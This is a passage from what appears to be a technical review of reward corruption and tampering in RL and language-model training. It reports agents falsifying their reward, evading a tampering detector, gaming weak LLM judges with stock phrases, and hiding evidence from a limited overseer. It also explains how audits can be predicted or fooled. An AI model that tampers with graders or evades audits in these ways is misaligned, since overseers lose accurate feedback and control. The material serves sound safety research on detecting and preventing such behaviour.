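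1. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass the threshold. (An adversary could hide a good state below the threshold, but would do more damage by using the same corruption to put a bad one above it.)
2. At most q of the states that pass are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most q/((1 − δ)|S|). In the worst case its true reward there is 0.
3. Every other state that passes has a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
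4. A higher δ makes the good states better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a guarantee of (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in 100 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. At least ten states meet it and at most one of them is corrupt, so the agent gets at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. The paper's example has 0.1% of states corrupt and a regret of about 0.06, which agrees with the formula. With two corrupt states in 100, an agent that maximizes observed reward could lose 99% of the attainable reward, but the quantiliser is still guaranteed about 0.74 on average.

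How much time a randomising agent spends in corrupt states depends on whether it randomises over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state. Common methods that occasionally try random actions will spend most of their time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that randomises between the two states will spend only half its time there.

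Everitt and colleagues also tested the quantiliser on their grid of 25 cells. With four good cells and one corrupt one, it averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, while Q-learning stayed below 0.01. Results varied a lot between runs because the quantiliser can, by chance, settle permanently in the corrupt cell. With only one good cell, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, less than the 0.45 that an even choice between the good and corrupt cells would earn.

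In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state. The paper's general version chooses among whole policies that get their rewards from different states, but it has to estimate the value of every policy first, which is impractical. Its guarantee is also much weaker if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

### Limits on the average ratio

Developers of language models usually limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio, measured in nats. An agent that always tampers has made tampering 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A limit of that size therefore permits constant tampering.

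A limit on chi-squared divergence is tighter than one on KL divergence and helps more, but it helps less than a cap on every action. Chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio rather than its logarithm, then subtracts 1, so large ratios count for more than they do in KL divergence. In the table, each limit is just loose enough to let the agent in the example make an honest attempt every time.

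| Quantity limited | Limit | Most tampering permitted | Tampering by the policy with the highest observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.20 nats | 41% | 8.9% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2.33 | 16% | 6.5% |
| Largest density ratio | 3.33 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In practice, developers often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. The best policy under this penalty is the one that exponential weights reach at s = 1/β, so the same results apply. Tampering reaches 50% at β = 1/34, and no choice of β gets the true reward above 0.84. Developers can't find the best β from the observed reward, because it keeps rising as β falls.

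Moya and colleagues show that a KL divergence of K limits the change in the probability of hacks to √(K/2). Guaranteeing this way that tampering rises by at most 2.3 percentage points would require a K of about 0.001 nats. But the same bound would then keep honest attempts from rising by more than 2.3 points. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar conflict even without false rewards. A KL penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty also lets training make the best responses rarer. Such a penalty pulls the policy back noticeably only after the probability of those responses has fallen exponentially.

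### Errors of unlimited size

KL limits can fail more badly if a false reward can be arbitrarily large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat observed reward as true reward plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. With a heavy-tailed error, any KL limit above zero allows a policy whose observed reward is arbitrarily high but whose true reward is hardly higher than the reference policy's.

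Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces such errors once in 1,000 outputs gains at least 10 in average observed reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.01 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs achieves the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats. A cap on the density ratio would rule out these policies, since they make some outputs at least 100,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

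If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without bound. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the errors often depend on true reward. For example, if errors vary more among mediocre outputs than among excellent ones, selecting for high observed reward can favour the mediocre outputs, even when the errors average zero.

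Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Bounded rewards, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rule out the effect. But bounding rewards can create a new error where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program's largest losses would no longer count in full.

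Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied stricter limits based on Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is a function of chi-squared divergence, and as the order goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that bounding a divergence of any order above 1 limits how much observed reward can rise. This prevents false reward from growing without limit but doesn't guarantee that true reward improves.

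In the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with a small reward model, and a stronger reward model that played no part in training stood in for true reward. Raising the size of each training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power created heavy tails without changing the ranking of outputs. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

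### Rewards that correlate at the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from one further piece of knowledge, the correlation r between observed and true reward under the reference policy. If σ_obs and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (σ_true/r) × [gain in observed reward/σ_obs − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

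In the invented example, the correlation across actions is 0.97 at the start. A policy that always tampers has a χ² of 99. The formula guarantees it no true reward, and it actually gets none. A policy that always makes honest attempts has a χ² of 2.33, so the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.75 (the actual figure is 0.9). A designer who knew r could therefore tell from observed rewards and density ratios that the honest policy was an improvement.

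For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as how they act there. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller for simulated diabetes patients on a reward that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes behaviour little, but over time it takes glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Unrestricted training lowered it to −599, training with a KL penalty on actions left it almost unchanged at −73.4, and training with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together raised it to −47.6.

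For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of comparison are the same, and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81. The strength of each penalty was chosen using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and instead train against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Their revised bound replaces χ² with χ² minus the square of the normalised gain in observed reward. This raises the guarantee for the honest policy in the example from 0.75 to 0.83. In their tests in five environments, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

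Both bounds apply only to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, because the correlation doesn't cover the others. Coverage also matters for training on a fixed set of human preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that training with a KL penalty can still exploit errors in the learned reward if the data cover the desired policy well but don't cover all the other policies that training might choose.

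### When good behaviour starts out rare

All of these limits restrain honest attempts as much as tampering. Suppose honest attempts had started at 0.3% instead of 30%. To make them nearly certain, λ would have to be about 333, and the cap on tampering would then be 333%, so it would have no effect. A smaller λ doesn't solve the problem. If the agent maximizes observed reward, its true reward peaks at only 0.21, when λ is about 77 and it tampers in 77% of tasks. The cap works in the original example because honest attempts start out 30 times as common as tampering.

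*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that quantilisers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy reference distribution would come from.

Developers sometimes loosen a limit in stages by making the current policy the new reference, which multiplies the caps. With λ = 3.3, the limit on tampering rises from 3.3% to 10.9% after one reset and 36% after two, and a third reset removes it. For a KL penalty, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that k rounds of training should end at the same policy as one round with a penalty k times weaker. But in its experiments, resets gave a significantly higher true reward than training in a single stage. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, not to where it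 would eventually end.

Another option is to change the starting point. If demonstrations of honest solutions raised the share of honest attempts from 0.3% to 30% and left tampering at 1%, a λ of 3.3 would be enough again. But the demonstrations would have to be clean. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a small share of cheating demonstrations was enough to make some models cheat.

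## Adding feedback that the learner cannot tamper with

A limit on how far the policy moves restrains both honest attempts and tampering, because it uses no information about which rewards are false. A second source of feedback can supply that information. An agent with a single reward signal cannot tell the mirrored worlds apart, because they produce identical rewards. But the worlds differ in the true value of some outcomes, so one reliable report about such an outcome rules out one of them.

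### Reports from outside the state

Everitt and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts its own reward, the agent has no other observation to check the false value against. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent receives, in each state, a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, often a different one. The reports could come from watching an expert act, stories about what people value, or occasional careful evaluations by a human.

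Suppose the house robot receives reports in both the kitchen and the shower that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. If at most one of the two places corrupts reports, these reports must be true, because the same false report could appear in both places only if both were corrupt. If the reports differed between the two places, the robot could not tell which were true, but it could find out by getting reports from a third place and taking the majority.

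Suppose at most q states corrupt the reports the agent receives there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get reports from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states in total. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them give the correct value. In the earlier example with ten states, two corrupt ones could give the agent a regret of 0.9 per step. With five sources for each state, its average regret would approach zero. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has received every report, which could take an extremely long time in a large environment.

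The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report is about. A sensor that fails when wet fits this assumption, but a supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are valuable violates it. She gives the same false report wherever the agent is, so a majority vote would confirm it.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and trains only on that score.

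Suppose that in the invented example, tampering changes whatever score arrives at that moment to 1. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees a score of 1 for tampering and an average of 0.9 for an honest attempt. With decoupling, an agent that tampers 1% of the time sees an average of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.901 when it asks about an honest attempt, and 0.01 when it asks about either of the other actions. Even if it tampered half the time, the averages would be 0.95 and 0.5. Tampering still produces false scores, but they occur equally often whichever action the agent asks about, as random errors do.

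Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds some amount c to the score, whatever the query. If δ(k) is the true score of the queried action k and π(k) its probability, the average update is

E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The two factors in the second term separate because the agent draws the query independently of the action that caused the corruption. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The second term therefore vanishes, leaving only the update from clean scores.

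They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, open to tampering | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
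| Ordinary rewards, secure | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no reason to seek out the blocks, although it still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on secure true rewards, so it could judge actions far better than many human supervisors.

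The guarantee fails if tampering can favour particular queries, for example by raising only the scores for questions about tampering. It is also of little use if one act of tampering sets every later score to 1, because the agent then has nothing left to learn from.

### Mostly false data and a few trusted examples

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant's *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017) studies list-decodable learning, in which a learner whose data is mostly false returns a short list of candidate answers. In the paper's semi-verified model, the learner also has a small set of trusted examples, which it can use to choose from the list.

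Suppose only a third of the customs official's records of bag weights are genuine, and the records form three equal clusters around 15, 30 and 45 kg. She can't tell from the records which cluster is real, so she weighs four bags herself. If bag weights have a standard deviation of 5 kg, the average of her four bags will typically be off by about 2.5 kg, which makes it a poor estimate of the true average. But it will be closest to the right cluster more than 99% of the time, and she can then estimate the average from that cluster, which may contain thousands of records.

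This assumes that the genuine records have enough structure to form a recognisable cluster, and that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the genuine records. The tampering agent's data fail the first assumption for attempts that involve tampering, because none of the rewards for tampering are genuine. Only the trusted examples can then supply the true value of tampering, but ten randomly chosen attempts would include no tampering about 90% of the time.

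### How many audits are enough

An audit is a resource-intensive check that reveals the true reward of one output. If 1% of attempts involve tampering, n random audits miss all of it with probability 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 audits to bring that probability below 5%. If 0.1% of attempts involve tampering, it takes 2,995.

Auditing only rewarded outputs takes fewer audits. The agent's first 1,000 tasks produce 280 rewards, ten of them for tampering, so 83 random audits of rewarded outputs give the same 95% chance of finding a case. If the audits find no tampering, that result applies only to the policy that produced those outputs and may not hold after further training.

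Audits can also change what the agent learns. Suppose a designer audits a random share a of accepted outputs and replaces the reward for any tampering found with a fine of P. Tampering then earns an average of

(1 − a) − aP = 1 − a(1 + P).

Honest attempts earn 0.9, which is more than tampering earns once a(1 + P) exceeds 0.1. That requires auditing more than 10% of accepted outputs if there is no fine, more than 5% if the fine is 1, and more than 1% if the fine is 9.

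Harder tasks need a larger a(1 + P). If honest attempts succeed only one time in five, it must exceed 0.8. If they never succeed, it must exceed 1, or tampering will still earn more reward than doing nothing. A large penalty also takes effect slowly when audits are rare. If an agent tampers in 1% of tasks and auditors check 1% of its accepted outputs, it receives a penalty about once in 10,000 tasks, and until then every act of tampering earns the full reward.

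A learner that can choose which rewards to verify needs far fewer checks. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider a bandit problem in which an attacker can falsify every reward after seeing the learner's action, but the learner can check the true reward. Their simplest method verifies every reward until it has identified the best action with high confidence, then takes that action in all remaining rounds and ignores the rewards. It needs on the order of log T/Δ² verifications for each inferior action, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the action's gap. For the three actions in the invented example and a million rounds, this comes to about 34 verifications in total, ignoring constant factors.

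Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret proportional to log T if the number of verifications is of a substantially smaller order. If the learner can make at most B verifications and the attacker can tamper without limit, the worst-case regret over problems with K actions is at least of order T√(K/B), so halving this bound takes four times as many verifications.

The difference between 34 and 299 arises because this learner deliberately tries each action, including tampering, and checks the result. That requires a list of actions to try. A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, and its designers may not know which count as tampering until an audit finds one.

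### Correcting the training update

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training. The obvious correction is to subtract a multiple of ∇p_H from each update, where p_H is the probability of a hack and ∇p_H points in the direction in which p_H grows fastest. This can also make correct outputs rarer, because they depend on the same model parameters as hacks.

Their projected audit correction first removes the part of ∇p_H that lies along the reward gradient g. The verifier's acceptance rate then keeps rising as fast as before, at least for the moment. Since every accepted output is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct outputs. If u is the part of ∇p_H that remains and λ the strength of the correction, hacks become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever

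λ|u|² > ∇p_H · g.

The left side is the effect of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would make hacks more common. Moya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the hacked share that holds if the correction stays strong enough relative to that share throughout training. The bound starts at the initial hacked share and moves towards a fixed level, which halves if λ doubles and the pressure towards hacks stays the same. The actual share may be anywhere below the bound, so it need not halve.

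The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Random audits can replace full coverage if each accepted output has a known chance of selection. A hack that had a 25% chance of selection counts four times when found, to make up for the three like it that the audits miss on average. This weighting is right on average, but a hack with a 1% chance of selection would count 100 times, which makes individual updates very noisy.

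In the digit-replacement experiment, ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and to 95.2% when a quarter of them were. These audits were always right. In a simpler simulated task, the correction without the projection at first made both hacks and correct answers rarer, while the projected version made only the hacks rarer.

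The projection would not help the agent in the invented example once it has stopped making lazy attempts. The agent can then only shift probability between honest attempts, which pass nine times in ten, and tampering, which always passes. Any move away from tampering lowers the acceptance rate, so the projection removes the whole correction and u is zero. Without the projection, the correction works provided λ exceeds 0.1. This is the same threshold as for a(1 + P), because the correction has the same average effect on the update as a penalty for tampering. The model in the digit experiment could learn to answer correctly every time, so it could stop hacking without lowering its acceptance rate.

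### Occasional access to an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder remedy in their arithmetic experiments, replacing the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. When the planted error had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten mostly restored normal progress, with some delay. The same frequency only slowed the collapse that the error caused in other cases, and they had to use the exact verifier in every second step to prevent it.

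In most cases the models kept producing the trigger in nearly every answer, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer and so provided no training signal, which left the models to learn from the exact steps alone. The flawed verifier's false positive rate would have stayed as high as before, even though the models were improving.

Which cases receive the trusted labels also matters. Models that learn from their own judgement instead of an answer key can become steadily more confident in shared mistakes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a study of such models by Wang and colleagues, in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they assigned them at random. Another method in the survey, JURY-RL, accepts a model's most common answer only if a program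 can verify a formal proof of it. In one comparison across nine benchmarks, it averaged 35.40, against 35.56 for training with the correct answers.

Targeting can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose a quick screen flags 5% of outputs, and these include 90% of the tampering. If 1% of all outputs involve tampering, 18% of the flagged ones do, and 16 audits of flagged outputs are enough for a 95% chance of finding a case, compared with 299 audits of randomly chosen outputs. But an agent that learns to avoid the screen would also avoid these audits, so some audits still have to be random.

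The same approach can find faults in a verifier before training. Gupta and Joshi report that one researcher audited 16 sample programs for each task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false rewards.

### Can a language model use a verified record?

All these methods use trusted feedback according to a fixed rule. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models could draw the right conclusion for themselves. In a simple game, one of two options earns a point, and a source reports the result of each round. After four rounds, the option that earns the point may change, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both. Either change alone produces the same reports, so Nik Khah added a verified record of one round's actual result. Because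 a source that starts lying never stops, comparing this record with the source's report shows whether the source is lying.

| Model | Lying source identified | Honest source called a liar, nothing changed | Honest source called a liar, options changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 99% | 26% | 48% |

The 38% figure is the strongest evidence of a problem, because the same model answered those questions perfectly when the prompt stated what had happened. Its errors also depended on which round the record covered, which should not have mattered. All three models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do much better.

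A correct diagnosis often had no effect on the models' choices. In a separate question, Nik Khah asked them which of two new options gave a reward. On histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as lying, they still chose the option it recommended more than 80% of the time. Llama acted on its diagnosis more often, but in fewer than half of cases.

False accusations limit how large a fine can usefully be. Suppose an auditor catches all the tampering it examines but also wrongly flags 38% of the honest successes. If it audits 1% of accepted outputs, a fine of 15 still leaves honest attempts slightly more rewarding than tampering. A fine of 300 would make both less rewarding than a lazy attempt, which earns nothing but is never audited, so the agent would learn to do no work.

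### Audits that the agent can predict or influence

The calculations so far assume that the agent can't tell which outputs the designer will audit. Suppose the designer audits 20% of tasks and imposes no fine, and the agent recognises half of these audits in advance and behaves honestly in them. Of the tasks that look unaudited, 11% are in fact audited, which is just enough for honest attempts to earn more reward on average than tampering. If the agent recognises 60% of the audits, the share falls to 9% and tampering earns more. If it recognises all of them, the auditor sees only honest work while the agent tampers in the other 80% of tasks.

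Selecting outputs to audit at random, after the agent has submitted them, removes the most obvious clues about which ones the designer will check. This does not help if the designer can audit only certain kinds of task, such as those with short answers, because the agent can learn to recognise those tasks. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback learned a similar distinction, and manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation.

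An agent may also learn to fool the audit. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering with the blocks, and it caught every case in a test on an agent that had not trained against it. They then used the detector to penalise a new agent and to end any episode in which the estimated probability of tampering was high. This agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than agents trained without a detector, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without ending the episode.

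Language models that act as auditors have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained to resist short strings known to make it accept wrong answers. In training, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42, but a fresh search found other strings that fooled such retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The survey lists protecting the trusted verifier from hacking as an open problem. Auditing more often does not help if whatever fools the ordinary verifier also fools the audit, because the audit then repeats the false reward.

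## Which corruption assumptions fit which kinds of tampering

Every theorem about contaminated rewards assumes something about how the false rewards are distributed. An assumption that fits an occasionally crashing test server may be badly wrong for an agent that can edit the test. Measurements of verifiers in use help distinguish these cases.

### An adversary and an agent that corrupts its own rewards

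The theorems mostly guard against an adversary who wants the learner to fail. An agent that tampers doesn't have that aim, which makes its false rewards easier to handle in some ways.

They are nearly all too high, for one thing. If an error lowers the reward for some action, training moves the policy away from that action and the error disappears from the data. An adversary gains most by doing the opposite of what tampering does, which is to lower the reward of the best action until the learner stops trying it. Suppose that false rewards are never too low. The best action then looks at least as good as it is, so whichever action has the highest observed reward must show at least the best action's true reward. For a policy that always takes this top-scoring action,

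regret per task ≤ its observed reward − its true reward.

A designer can estimate the right-hand side by auditing a sample of the trained policy's outputs. For the agent that always tampers, the difference is 1 and the regret is 0.9. If an adversary has hidden the best action, the same audit could find nothing wrong, because the rewards for the action the policy settled on might all be correct. The bound also fails if tampering lowers honest rewards indirectly, as in Metoyer's grid world, where the free action used up the rewards for useful steps.

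Self-caused corruption is also consistent. A gap in a set of tests lets the same wrong program through every time, so a designer who finds the gap can fix it permanently, whereas an adversary could switch to a different form of corruption. Self-caused corruption also affects only actions that the policy tries, so a flaw that no output reaches does no harm.

But consistency means that more data do not help. Repeating a check exposes random mistakes but not an edited test, which passes every time. The errors also fall in the worst place, on actions that training is making more common. Under Huber contamination or malicious noise, by contrast, the adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random.

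### Five sources of false rewards

The table shows whether each of five assumptions fits each of five sources of false rewards. A "fixed rate" means that the share of false rewards stays the same during training. A "small budget" means that their total stays far below the number of rewards. A "trusted subset" is a set of outputs whose true rewards the designer can find out.

| Source | Fixed rate | Independent of the action | Few corrupt states | Known, small budget | Trusted subset | Applicable result |
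|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker that fails at random | Yes | Yes | No, every outcome is affected a little | No, the total grows with training | Yes, by repeating the check | Angluin and Laird's sample bound; learning improves if J > 0 |
| Blind spot the policy cannot trigger | Roughly | No | Yes, a limited set of tasks | No, but the designer can estimate the rate | Yes, from better tests or a corrected key | Agnostic noise, with a loss limited by the share of affected tasks |
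| Blind spot the policy can trigger | No | No | Often, but two can be enough for near-total loss | No | Often | Everitt and colleagues' worst case of 1 − 1/n; a cap on the density ratio |
| Judge who can be misled | Only if the judge is strong enough | No | No | No | Only from someone who sees or knows more | Moya and colleagues' limits on the training record; audit correction |
| Grader the policy can alter | No | No | No, one change can affect every later reward | No | Only outside the agent's reach | The no-free-lunch theorem; decoupled feedback if enough sources stay intact |

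The budget column is "no" for all five faults because Liu and colleagues' main algorithms need a known limit on total corruption, and each fault can keep producing false rewards for as long as training lasts.

### Failures that look random

The random model fits a test that times out because its server is busy well, but it does not fit many other failures that look random. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, and 38.5% of them were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the answer key only in language, formatting or notation. Such errors are not random, because they depend on how the model writes. This dependence is fairly harmless, since a model can learn the accepted format without getting worse at the task.

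The direction of the errors varies with the kind of checker. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a Youden's index J of about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50. Both values are well above zero, which would be enough for learning from these rewards to work if the errors were random.

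Failures may also cluster. In one study the survey covers, failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although problem difficulty may explain part of this. With that much correlation, eight answers give about as much information on the checker's failure rate as 1.7 independent ones, so estimating J requires many different problems, not just many answers.

### Leaky tests that did not get leakier

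In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how natural gaps in a set of tests affect training. MBPP, a standard collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extension adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 of the problems, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in some runs and the additional tests in others.

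With the original tests, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points. On problems outside the training set, models trained with them did 0.2 points worse than the others, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for this loss. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives and found that about 48% were clearly wrong programs. In most of the other cases, the additional tests were at fault, or the program had followed a different convention or run out of time.

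The wrong programs shared no single trick that the model could have repeated. On the problem where they were most persistent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training favours neither. In about 12% of the groups where anything passed, all the passing programs were false positives, so training reinforced wrong answers in those groups, but their share didn't grow.

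Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and got the same result. The evidence against growth is good for DeepSeek Coder but weak for Llama-3.2-1B, because the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

Errors like these come close to agnostic noise, in which a false labelling rule is fixed in advance and covers a limited share of cases. Zhang's check of the untrained model's programs flagged 77 of the 250 problems as leaky. On those problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. If a policy could learn each problem separately, its average loss could not exceed the share of affected problems, here 31%. The measured loss on new problems was far smaller, so the theorem's bound holds here but is very loose.

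Whether a policy can trigger a blind spot in the tests also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which a program searched for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. A stronger model that can work out what a test leaves unchecked might be able to trigger errors through the same gaps.

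### Blind spots that a policy finds

Natural verifiers have triggers too, as the survey shows. Some language-model judges accept answers that consist only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase. These answers raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When researchers trained a model against a susceptible judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers and within about 170 steps.

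As with the planted triggers, neither a low initial error rate nor a small number of triggers offers much protection. A cap on the density ratio still works if the trigger is rare under the reference policy, but that is hard to establish. Zhang's check used 4,000 programs, 16 for each of 250 problems. A trick that the untrained model used once in 10,000 outputs would have a 67% chance of not appearing among them. Such a check can find errors the model makes often, but training may amplify rarer ones.

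### Judges who can be misled

A judge without an answer key has to notice mistakes, and better models make mistakes that are harder to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's solutions. The drop mentioned earlier, from 68% to 17% of wrong solutions rejected, occurred when Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematical solutions by Qwen3-32B instead of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Weaker models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. The judges got only slightly better at recognising correct solutions as the models that wrote them got stronger.

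The contamination rate can fall despite this deterioration. Suppose the judge always accepts 95% of correct solutions, and the weaker model is right half the time and the stronger one 90% of the time. The share of wrong verdicts then falls from 18.5% to 12.8%, because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the judge to miss. But J falls from 0.63 to 0.12, which means the judge is much worse at telling good solutions from bad ones when they come from the stronger model.

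Zhou and colleagues compared different models, whereas *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed single models through training. Every 25 steps, it took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. Before training, the same judge had wrongly given credit in only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. That figure covers all verdicts, whereas training had concentrated on the answers that gained credit.

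With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend, and for the medical questions it stayed between 15% and 21%. So it may be reasonable to assume a roughly constant error rate if the judge is strong enough for the policy it grades. With either judge, the kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. A typical mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion. Training seems to have created more opportunities for the same errors, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a judge.

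Trusted labels are harder to get in this case. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the stronger judge, judges that did not use the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. More accurate verdicts on the same criteria would not have revealed this problem.

Human judges who see only part of what happened can be misled even if they perceive that part correctly. Suppose a supervisor watches the house robot through a camera that shows only the kitchen counter. The robot can wash the dirty dishes or hide them in a cupboard. Until now, 95% of clear counters have meant clean dishes, so she gives a clear counter a reward of 0.95. Washing clears the counter in time on nine days out of ten and earns 0.855 on average, while hiding the dishes always clears it and earns 0.95. As the robot switches to hiding the dishes, the share of clear counters that mean clean dishes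 falls from 95% to zero, but a clear counter still looks the same on her screen.

Her inference was sound for the old policy. Ten supervisors with the same camera would all make the same mistake, so neither a majority vote nor more footage would correct it, but one look into the cupboard would. Limited sight can also discourage useful work, since the robot gets no reward for cleaning a hall she never sees and may stop.

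### Graders within the agent's reach

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a different structural flaw, including one that allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

An altered grader differs from a flawed one because the alteration may last into later tasks. If the designer restores the grader after every task, an agent that alters it in 1% of tasks gets 1% of its rewards from an altered grader. If the designer never restores it, the chance that the grader is still intact falls to one half after 69 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, an average of about 900 rewards would come from an altered grader, and most of those could be for honest attempts. The rate of false rewards could then exceed the rate at which the agent tampers. Restoring the grader after every task prevents this, but it doesn't stop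 training from making tampering more common.

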